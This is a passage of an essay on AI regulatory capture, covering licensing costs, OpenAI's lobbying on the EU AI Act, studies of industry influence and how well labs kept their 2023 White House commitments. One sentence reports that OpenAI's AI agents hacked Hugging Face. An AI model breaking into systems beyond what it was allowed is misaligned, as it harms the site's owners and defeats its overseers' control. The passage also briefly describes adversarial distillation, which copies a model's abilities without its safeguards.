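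The frontier labs fit Stigler's model in some ways. There are few of them, so they can organise easily, and they understand a difficult subject far better than voters do. But they disagreed about what they wanted, and a divided industry is less likely to get the regulation it asks for. Meta was as large and established as any of them, yet its chief scientist denounced licensing, which was supposed to protect such companies.

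### Baptists and bootleggers

AI safety advocates were not selling models, but the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Baptists and bootleggers" gives them a reason to worry about this objection. Two groups can support the same rule for different reasons. In the usual illustration, Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling liquor illegally. The Baptists made a respectable public case for the law, which the bootleggers could not have made themselves.

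Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in a June 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z. He wrote that "the Baptists are naive ideologues, the Bootleggers are cynical operators", and that the bootleggers win. He counted some safety researchers as bootleggers too, because they earned salaries or grants for raising the alarm. According to The Decoder's summary, he proposed instead that big companies should be free to build AI as fast as they could, but that the government should not protect them from competition.

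Andreessen's main historical example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He wrote that reformers had wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks took over the process and ended up much larger. This isn't a very strong example, because banks might have grown even more without the law, and their size alone does not show what their lobbyists achieved.

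In July Andreessen described the barrier more specifically. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, reported his view that the companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the business without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". He thought they wanted protection from open-source developers as well as startups. When Confino asked which big companies he meant, a spokesperson for his firm declined to give examples.

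Andreessen had his own interests in opposing regulation. He sat on Meta's board, as Confino noted. His venture capital firm, a16z, mentioned in a later op-ed against AI rules that it had met thousands of startups building applications on open-source language models. The firm makes money by investing in such companies, so it would lose if regulation made those models scarce or expensive.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the argument more carefully. It accepted that many safety advocates were "undoubtedly sincere" and thought it would be unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators. But it argued that they could still contribute to capture by meeting repeatedly with lawmakers who know little about AI and gradually persuading them to see it mainly as a source of danger. In its account, lawmakers then want controls and need technical help to write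 them, which industry experts are glad to provide. Advocates also make it less embarrassing for politicians to support rules that benefit large companies. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, made a similar point when he told TheWrap that doomers might be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms".

R Street thought the labs had a strong motive to shut out competitors. It described a market in which five or six companies took turns in the lead, with another ten close behind, and in which quality-adjusted prices had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Companies under that much pressure might well look to the government for relief, but these figures are not evidence that the labs tried to do so. R Street also objected to much more than licensing, preferring to leave AI governance to insurers, voluntary standards bodies and other private arrangements.

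The comparison with Prohibition is slightly misleading, because bootleggers profited by breaking the ban, while a licensed lab would profit by obeying a rule that others could not afford to follow. The theory also requires both groups to want roughly the same rule. In 2023, Altman and many advocates wanted a licence for the most powerful models. But an advocate who accepted everything R Street said could still ask for a version that was expensive for OpenAI and free for startups.

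### The cost of a licence to a large lab and to a startup

A hypothetical example shows why the design of a licence matters. Suppose it requires safety tests, outside audits and a legal team, which together cost $5 million a year whatever the company's size. Suppose also that a large lab has yearly revenue of $10 billion and a startup has $20 million.

| | Large lab | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
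| Cost if everyone needs a licence | $5 million, or 0.05% of revenue | $5 million, or 25% of revenue |
| Cost if a threshold exempts the startup | $5 million, or 0.05% of revenue | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the licence costs the startup 500 times as large a share of its revenue as it costs the large lab. The large lab would hardly notice the cost, and might gladly pay it to be rid of a competitor. This disadvantage arises even if nobody lobbies for it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, acknowledges that approval systems can favour older and larger producers even without capture, because experienced applicants tend to get quicker decisions and have less to prove. Delay also costs money. Stigler cited an estimate that federal reviews made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 per cent more expensive than gas sold within a state.

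With the exemption, the startup pays nothing and the large lab is at a slight disadvantage. Altman had proposed roughly this lighter treatment for small developers in May 2023, months before LeCun accused him. *Certified Safe* would likewise apply its process only to frontier models. If the threshold stays where Altman wanted it, the objection is much weaker.

A startup might want to build a frontier model itself. If the threshold covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, a startup that had raised that much would pay another $5 million for the licence, or 5 per cent more. That would be annoying, but it would rarely decide whether the company could compete. The more serious danger is that officials could delay or refuse the licence, and an established company could lobby them to do so.

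The harder problem is that thresholds go out of date, as Altman had acknowledged. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan explained why in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2023. Hardware gets cheaper and methods improve, so the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image-recognition system to the same performance became 44 times cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a company could already train Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, for less than $1 million.

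If costs fell at the rate of those image systems, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 million a little over four years later. A $5 million licence would then add 50 per cent to the cost instead of 5 per cent. If the regulator required a licence for models above a certain level of ability, more and more small companies would need one. It could instead set the threshold by computing power, which would let small companies stay below it, but increasingly dangerous models could stay below it too, and safety advocates would press for a lower threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that a licence for only the most powerful models would "at most, buy a few years of time".

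Advocates might reply that a few years is a long time when the technology moves this fast, and that a legislature can revise a threshold in either direction. LeCun's supporters would answer that the large labs would be involved in any revision. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Critics were already calling the figure arbitrary that autumn, according to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, which also argued that not every safety rule amounts to capture.

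An exemption for small developers may also fail to protect the many startups that build their products on larger developers' open models rather than training large models of their own. If a licence condition stopped Meta from releasing its next Llama, those startups would need no licence but would lose the model they relied on, and some would have to buy access to one from OpenAI or Google. This is probably the best version of Ng's and LeCun's argument, since the exemption does not answer it.

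Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing could also make AI less safe. When thousands of applications run on the same model, a flaw in that model affects all of them. If one model screens job applicants for many employers, it may reject the same person everywhere. They also expected licensed companies to gain influence over policy, because those companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

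Their two main claims are in tension, though. They argued that governments could not enforce a licence because malicious developers would ignore it, and also that a licence would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. If enforcement is that weak, a licence would not really shut competitors out. Both claims could be partly true if honest companies stayed out and dishonest ones did not, which would be about the worst possible result. But the developers most likely to break the law would need a great deal of hardware to build a frontier model, and that much hardware is harder to hide than a copy of Falcon.

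Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously may also see fewer frontier developers as a benefit, because inspectors can watch five companies more easily than fifty, and five can more easily agree to slow down. Ng saw the smaller number only as a loss. People who disagree about how great the risk is will therefore disagree about licensing, even if they accept the same estimate of its effect on competition.

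### Why safety rules may be easy to capture

Thomas Metcalf gave the objection a fuller academic treatment in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025). He argued that AI safety has "enormous potential" for regulatory capture and complained that only a few authors had raised the alarm. He urged caution about safety rules, described the harms that captured rules could do, and criticised several proposals for preventing capture.

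*Law Proofing the Future* takes from Metcalf three conditions that favour regulatory capture, and all three affect licensing. Because methods improve quickly, someone has to keep updating the licensing threshold. The companies know most about what their models can do, so an agency would probably ask them where to set it. Because the leading companies are few and rich, they can afford to keep experts in Washington while the agency decides.

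In Stigler's model, voters pay little attention, but surveys have found that 62 to 79 per cent of people support regulating AI. This support makes it easier to pass a law, but few survey respondents will ever read the technical standards, and a company that wanted to keep out competitors could put a barrier there.

*Law Proofing the Future* describes one way large companies can shut out competitors, which is to promote standards that resemble their own internal practices. Competitors that work differently or have less money then struggle to comply. This is uncomfortable for the advocates who hoped governments would base laws on the labs' own safety policies. If the law requires a test that Anthropic already runs, Anthropic has no extra costs, while a newcomer has to build the test from scratch. The same worry applies to the American-led standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026.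 He modelled it on FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Metcalf's conditions explain why companies would have a lot of influence over AI rules, but not whether they would use that influence to make the rules stricter.

### What the labs should do if the objection is right

Companies sometimes lobby for strict rules in order to hurt competitors. ProMarket (2022), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, cites Hewlett Packard, which pushed for tougher environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. But this may not be the usual pattern. An essay in ProMarket (2021), by an economist who had worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, argued that industries often, "perhaps mainly", resist new regulation. They opposed the consumer laws of the Progressive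 Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s, and set about shaping what a regulator did only once it existed. On that view, Stigler's theory better explains how an agency behaves once it exists than why the government created it.

LeCun, Ng and Andreessen were making a fairly bold claim about the labs that later events could test. If the lab leaders called for regulation in 2023 to protect themselves from competition, their companies should support strict binding rules when a legislature offers them. They should be keenest on a licence that everyone needs, and less keen on a bill that exempts startups and makes only the largest developers pay for the harm they cause, since such a bill would cost them money without keeping competitors out.

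## The objection that the labs would weaken any rule that bound them

Other critics expected chief executives to go on praising regulation in general while their lobbyists tried to delay, narrow or block any rule that would cost the companies money. This is the charge of corrosive capture. If it is right, a lab will fight hardest against the strictest rules, including the universal licence that a company seeking protection from competitors ought to want.

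David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta's responsible AI team, described this pattern to a Senate panel in September 2024. According to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*, he said that chief executives called for regulation and then lobbyists came in "with the goal of killing or hobbling" it. A company could also gain in both ways from a single rule, if it were too weak to change the company's own conduct but required enough paperwork to burden a newcomer.

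### A licence that asks too little

LeCun and Ng thought small companies would find it too hard to get a licence, but Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, worried that large companies would get one too easily. After the May 2023 Senate hearing, she told The Verge that licensing could become "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies point to their licence, carry on with business as usual and "don't face any real liability when these systems go wrong".

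An agency might license a chatbot after testing whether it can copy itself or help make a biological weapon. If the chatbot then gave a sick person dangerous medical advice, the company could tell a court that a federal agency had examined and approved its product, although the agency never tested for that danger. Whether this defence worked would depend on the law. A legislature could remove much of West's objection by stating that a licence does not protect its holder from lawsuits, but the companies would have a strong reason to lobby against that provision.

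The choice of tests matters too. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher whom Google had forced out after she wrote about the harms of language models, saw some appeal in licences, perhaps for individual developers. But she told The Verge that companies must not be able to bend the standards easily. She cited Clearview AI, which sold facial recognition to police forces by claiming that it was 100 per cent accurate. Experts said the company had used skewed tests.

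West also objected to the emphasis on future dangers, saying that AI executives "position accountability right out into the future", usually by talking about artificial general intelligence. Altman had done something similar when he told Hirono that the licence was not meant for existing models. The Verge noted that nobody at the hearing mentioned AI-driven surveillance, and that facial recognition came up only once, in passing, although its errors had already led police to arrest innocent people.

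She had similar doubts about audits, which Altman had also proposed. In remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, she said audits would leave under-resourced outsiders to police companies worth billions, "a fairly weak foundation" for a law. She thought executives also encouraged the idea that AI was too difficult for Congress to understand. The AI Now Institute quotes her calling this "a convenient narrative" because it moved responsibility from elected officials to the industry.

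West is right that a promise to accept rules later is easy to make. It is harder to show that talk of extinction prevented action on present harms, which would require evidence such as a facial recognition bill that senators dropped to focus on superintelligence. European lawmakers debated both present harms and extinction that year, and their draft AI Act banned uses such as predictive policing. Still, many safety advocates were themselves concerned mainly with future models, so a rule that exempted every current product did not look suspicious to them.

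### Whether sincerity would make a difference

Marcus worried about both kinds of capture. In *Two models of AI oversight*, published in June 2023, he warned of governments "making rules that entrench the incumbents whilst doing too little for humanity". He had sat three feet from Altman at the Senate hearing and thought him at least partly sincere, but did not think this mattered much. He had heard that Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's models, which would let its chief executive, Satya Nadella, race ahead if he wanted to, even if Altman was worried.

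Marcus had asked the Senate for a review before release. He also wanted independent audits after release and strong liability laws, but he did not expect to get these if companies set the rules. On the hearing's second anniversary, he wrote of an "about-face" in AI regulation in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (Marcus, 2025).

Some people in AI safety developed this into an argument about the whole industry. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a lab depends on investors and on the companies that supply its computing power. These backers expect a return, and if a lab keeps withholding models for the public good, they can support a rival instead. The lab then falls behind the frontier. The companies that remain there will be the ones that pursue profit, whatever their founders believed. Such companies usually resist rules that reduce their profits, and they try to shape the rules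 they can't stop.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 seemed to support this objection. The company's non-profit board fired Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and within days he was back in charge. Former insiders made a similar argument to the Senate in autumn 2024, a few weeks before OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion. They warned that huge investments would probably undermine any voluntary commitments the companies made, according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

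But the argument is stronger against voluntary promises than against laws. Suppose a precaution costs a lab $200 million a year, and a lab that takes it alone loses another $1 billion in sales to less careful rivals. Taking the precaution alone then costs $1.2 billion. If a law makes every rival take it too, the cost falls to $200 million. A chief executive who fears a catastrophe might think the precaution worth that much, and competition would then be a reason to support the law.

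The bargain is worse for a lab if the law does not cover foreign rivals, or if liability and delays cost far more than $200 million. A lab might also accept the law in principle and still lobby to reduce its own costs. Even so, investors and competition evidently do not fully determine a lab's position on regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI both depended on outside capital in 2025 and took opposite sides on SB 53, although that law cost Anthropic little.

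### Critics inside the safety movement

Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture, thought that safety advocates were helping the labs avoid strict rules. In October 2023, he and a co-author who signed only as Gabe published an angry essay in which they claimed that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards artificial general intelligence should stop, but would not say so. Leahy and Gabe said that some kept quiet to preserve their ties with the labs and seem reasonable to politicians. Instead, these advocates publicly endorsed responsible scaling policies, which are company plans that tie further development to safety measures.

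According to the essay, this hurt the case for a halt. When its authors asked for one, people told them that most of the safety community disagreed. Amodei had used Anthropic's scaling policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. If this account is right, the labs hardly needed to lobby against a halt, because many of the people who wanted one never asked for it.

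Leahy and Gabe called the silence lying, and several readers objected. One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that is what a legislature might pass. Another wondered whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the labs' safety teams actually believed what Leahy and Gabe wanted them to confess. The accusation fits Karnofsky poorly, since he wrote that same month that the world would stop developing advanced AI if everyone shared his views. But the practical advice in that post was to support company policies, and politicians were more likely to hear the advice than his view on stopping.

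One reader who did not fully agree with the essay still thought the lab leaders had been less than frank with Congress. At the May hearing, Blumenthal asked Altman about his earlier remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then turned to jobs, and Altman talked about jobs too. After Marcus objected that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear, Altman said the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", which is much milder than the extinction statement he signed two weeks later.

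Holly Elmore of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, came to AI from animal advocacy. She thought safety advocates relied almost entirely on an "inside game" of research, jobs at the labs and quiet influence. She expected this to go badly because the labs had no need to give anything in return. In her experience, meat companies agreed to welfare reforms after protesters made it more expensive to refuse. She wanted similar public pressure on AI companies and a requirement that they prove their models were safe.

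Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), and asked each of them what the safety movement had got wrong. Three said it was too cosy with the big AI companies. They noted that many safety researchers worked there, might want their own employer to win the race, and in some cases could never speak freely about it, even after leaving. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, though concern about safety had helped to inspire all three. Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, thought Conjecture was harming the cause by attacking proposals he considered sensible, such as scaling policies, for not going far enough.

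Daniel Filan, one of the 17, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Pringle (2024), in *Asking Big Tech to police AI is like turning to ‘oil companies’*, reported that the oil comparison also came up at a Fortune conference in London where Leahy spoke. Filan was less sure than Leahy about what to do. He thought the movement needed some balance between working with companies and opposing them, and found it hard to tell which worked better.

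Three of the 17 interviewees raised this view, but the other 14 did not necessarily disagree, because McLean did not put the same points to everyone and counted a view only when someone thought it important enough to raise. He changed his questions as he went along and chose people partly because he could reach them. He interviewed nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, which was generally more pessimistic about the labs. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, had the impression that the 17 were not very independent of Open Philanthropy. The interviews show that serious people in the field held this view, but they can't show how many.

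By 2024 Anthropic, the lab that safety advocates trusted most, also faced some of this criticism. A writer quoted in *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* complained that Anthropic's policy team seemed to have asked for almost nothing beyond voluntary commitments and optional tests, and that the company had joined TechNet, an industry group that opposed SB 1047.

### OpenAI's lobbying on the European AI Act

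In 2023 critics had evidence as well as theory. On 20 June, five weeks after Altman's Senate testimony, TIME published documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described how the company had tried to change the European Union's planned AI Act.

The Act would put its strictest duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials that they worried about general-purpose systems falling into this category by default. An official who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper with four main requests:

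- **General-purpose systems.** A draft exempted developers who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had reason to think that people might misuse the system anyway. OpenAI wanted to delete the second part. Developers would keep the exemption if they also assessed the danger of misuse periodically and took reasonable steps against it.
- **Generated text and images.** An amendment would have made a system high-risk if its text could pass for a human's, or if its audio or video could pass for a recording of a real person. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to rely on the Act's rules about labelling AI content instead.
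- **Changes to a system.** A substantial change would trigger a new official assessment. OpenAI asked for an exception for changes that made a system safer, with a duty to reverse a change if it turned out to do harm.
- **Schools and jobs.** OpenAI accepted that a system which decides whom to hire should count as high-risk, but not one that helps to write a job advertisement or draft exam questions for a teacher to review.

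Some of this was sensible, since a company shouldn't have to wait for an assessment before repairing a dangerous fault. The draft on misuse also had a flaw, because a company that looked for misuse could lose its exemption while one that avoided looking kept it. But OpenAI's solution would have kept general-purpose developers outside the high-risk rules in return for precautions that it said it was already taking. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read the paper for TIME and summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to accept them as a legal minimum.

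OpenAI initially got much of what it wanted. The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment on generated content and did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. Instead it created a category of "foundation models" with fewer duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME it had supported this category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. Parliament still had to negotiate with national governments, and the rules changed again.

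OpenAI told TIME that European policymakers had asked for the paper, and that in it the company had described how it released systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft Act based on that experience. It said that since then the Act had changed a great deal and OpenAI had spoken publicly about the technology's growing abilities. It said it still supported the goal of safe AI in Europe.

OpenAI sent the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate to require licences, so the company could have changed its mind. The paper also concerned GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, which were far weaker than the future systems Altman wanted licensed. But in May 2023, the month of his testimony, Altman told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon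 withdrew the threat.

OpenAI's influence is also hard to measure. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same general idea, that the strictest duties should fall on whoever puts a system to a high-risk use. The American government agreed. In October 2022 it told the Europeans that managing these risks would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" for all general-purpose developers, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Brookings (2022) had called one of the proposed rules for general-purpose systems harmful that August. European lawmakers might have narrowed the category even if OpenAI had never written to them.

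The episode is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted. A company seeking a barrier against competitors should have welcomed the high-risk label, since every rival with a general-purpose model would also have had to pay to comply. OpenAI opposed the label for all of them. One could answer that OpenAI was still fairly small in 2022 and might have struggled to pay for compliance, but that is also a reason to expect lobbying against costly rules. By June 2023, advocates who expected OpenAI to help pass binding rules had public evidence that it might not.

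### What researchers found about industry influence

Two later studies examined influence on policy across the industry. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society. The paper does not count failed lobbying, or a bad law that no company had asked for, as capture.

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. This is closer to West's fear than LeCun's. Wei and colleagues remark that most people who discuss capture in AI mean only the kind that keeps competitors out, and they doubt the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation. They list 15 ways in which companies can influence policy. The experts named these six most often, as Wei and colleagues report:

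| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering the debate towards some problems and away from others, or supplying the default standards |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and testimony |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, who then influence policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Choosing which facts to share with officials or withhold from them |
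| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for people they see as important |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists and what they publish |

A company that sets the agenda may never have to lobby against a bill, because legislators are already discussing the questions it prefers. Altman's Senate appearance arguably helped set the agenda in this way, as did the publicity that safety advocates gave him, though advocates also had their own reasons for wanting Congress to discuss dangerous future models.

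In the second study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They tested the list on 25 articles and used another 75, all from Reuters, to see which mechanisms were common. They found 249 instances. The two most frequent groups were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or disputed readings of existing laws on matters such as copyright, privacy and competition. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires something else.

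The figure of 249 does not measure how much capture there is, because newspapers report conflicts more readily than quiet compliance and the study counts some things as capture that Wei and colleagues would not. For example, a company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law without necessarily having changed it. Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive and interpretive, and say that it does not try to measure the extent of capture or identify its causes. They still want policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency.

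Neither study can show that industry influence made a particular rule weaker than it would otherwise have been. Wei and colleagues recorded the beliefs of 17 informed people, none of whom could observe what Congress would have done without the lobbyists. Birhane and colleagues relied on news reports. To establish the cause, a researcher would need a comparison, such as between similar bills that met different amounts of lobbying, or between successive drafts of one bill, with records of who asked for each change. TIME's documents came closer to this than either study, but they could not separate OpenAI's influence from Microsoft's or the American government's.

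A third paper is more uncomfortable for safety advocates because it concerns research that many of them do. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use tests for dangerous capabilities, and methods for making models behave as intended, to steer governments towards voluntary standards. A company that runs the tests looks responsible and becomes the authority on how to run them. It can also argue that the tests are too new to put into law. In 2023 OpenAI urged the American government to focus on developing "nascent" methods of evaluation. The next year Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the immaturity of this science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

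Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies' stated reasons are false. The science was immature, and a law that locked in a bad test could have done harm. But the labs employed many of the people who could improve the tests and controlled access to the models, so they had considerable influence over when the science would be mature enough. In September 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing their models with government testing bodies, though no law required it. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw this as part of an effort to prevent strict American and British rules.

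## What the voluntary commitments and the Frontier Model Forum delivered

The White House appointed nobody to check whether companies kept the promises they made in July 2023, so outsiders tried to do so with little information. In December 2024, seventeen months after Amazon signed, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025) emailed the company's press office to ask for a statement on its progress. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had called adherence "patchy" after the first year.

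*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. It scored 16 companies: the original seven, eight more that signed in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

### How the companies scored

The promises were too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues turned phrases from the text into 30 yes-or-no questions. The promise on social harm, for example, became four questions. It commits companies to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. To get the point for its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

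Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 questions for all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole group settled the rest. A company got a point only for evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024, not for press reports or leaks.

The last column below averages the scores of the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by then: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

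| Promise | Questions | What a company had to show | All 16 | Forum members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 3 | Red-teaming by staff, red-teaming by outsiders, and attention to every danger listed in the text | 35% | 67% |
| Sharing information | 4 | Private sharing with companies and with government, and membership of a forum that shares information on risks | 53% | 83% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | A secure environment, a programme against insider threats, and access only for staff who need it | 17% or 23% | 44% |
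| Reports of flaws | 2 | Bounties or prizes, and AI systems covered by any existing bounty scheme | 34% | 75% |
| Marking AI content | 4 | Marks on sound and on images, a detection tool, and work on shared standards | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 7 | Reports on abilities, limits, proper and improper uses, safety tests, social risks and adversarial testing | 64% | 81% |
| Research on social harm | 4 | Strong trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy work and child protection | 55% | 75% |
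| Public benefit | 3 | Research on major problems, training for workers and students, and public education about AI | 35% | 50% |

The average company scored about 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. There are two averages for weight security because Palantir has no points in the text of the study but full marks in the table of scores.

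The score for marking content is high partly because Wang and colleagues gave the points to the many companies that make no audio or image models. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84 per cent, better than for any other promise. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

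Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were less generous when a company assessed itself. Meta thought it had kept the promise on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that was not public.

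These scores measure disclosure, which can differ from conduct. Only the promise on public reporting committed a company to publishing anything, so a company with excellent security could score zero for security by keeping its practices secret. A company could also get full marks for describing a good procedure that it then ignored. OpenAI scored highest, yet in September 2026 The New York Times reported that it had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models for months before its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

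The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody recorded what each company was doing in June 2023, before the first group signed. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the promises suited how those companies already worked, not because they took the promises more seriously. The same doubt applies to the Forum, because a company has to show a track record of safety before it can join.

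### Outside testing

The companies promised to use independent experts when testing major new models. By the end of 2024, eight of the 16 had published evidence of doing so. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which all signed in July 2023, had not. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their testing covered every danger on the White House's list, including biological weapons and self-replication.

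Although the promise did not require government testing, OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, direct access to their models. In May 2026 the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test new models before release. The agency later took the announcement down, CIO Dive reported.

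By then Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. That alarmed the Trump administration, and in June the president signed an order inviting companies to let officials examine their strongest models up to 30 days before launch. The first draft had set a limit of 90 days, and technology companies had pushed for less, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026), even though they could decline to join the scheme.

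In August the leading companies met officials at the White House, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework for these reviews. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration had kept the details private, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found on 10 September that it still had not released them. This secrecy was a step back from 2023, when the White House commitments were vague but public, so anyone could try to check whether a company had kept them.

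At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models could do, independent audits, and a board committee at each company to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

Outside testing has grown since 2023, when the companies promised only to consult experts they chose themselves. The White House commitments probably explain only part of that growth. They helped make such testing normal, and two companies went beyond them within about a year. Most of the remaining growth came in 2026, after Mythos frightened officials.

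### Protection of model weights

The promise to guard unreleased model weights had the worst scores of the eight voluntary commitments. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get it back.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored two out of three. Anthropic described a programme against insider threats, while Microsoft and OpenAI described secure research environments and access controls. Amazon and Google each scored one, and Meta scored zero. Meta did not break the promise by releasing its Llama models, because the promise covers only proprietary and unreleased weights.

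A company has a reasonable excuse for not describing its defences in detail, since the description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had publicly satisfied each of the three questions. The others could probably have said more without weakening their security. An independent inspector bound by confidentiality would have been a better solution, but the commitment did not provide for one.

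The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on basic security practices in July 2024. In testimony to a House subcommittee, the Forum's director recommended familiar measures such as access controls, penetration tests and continuous monitoring (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The advice is sensible, but it doesn't show which members follow it.

Meserole also described adversarial distillation, in which a rival sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains many of the strong model's abilities but none of its safeguards, without anyone stealing the weights. A company could therefore keep the 2023 promise and still lose much of what the promise was meant to protect.

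### What the Frontier Model Forum produced

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, and the Forum still had six members in June 2026. It has dropped its founding definition of a frontier model, which excluded every model already released. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines the term as a general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least a year. Member companies fund the Forum through fees and supply its whole board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025, far less than the $6.6 billion that OpenAI alone raised in autumn 2024.

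The AI Safety Fund is the Forum's most tangible product. The founders and several philanthropic donors announced it in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, and it later grew to $12 million. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for a 322-question test of whether a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Regulators, academics and company safety teams can use the test.

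In an announcement reposted as AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), the founders presented the fund as an important part of keeping their White House promise on reports of flaws. That stretches the promise somewhat, because the companies had promised to reward people who find faults in their systems, and a research grant for a new test is useful but different. Most Forum members also ran their own bounty schemes, and Forum members averaged 75 per cent on this promise, against 10 per cent for the other ten companies.

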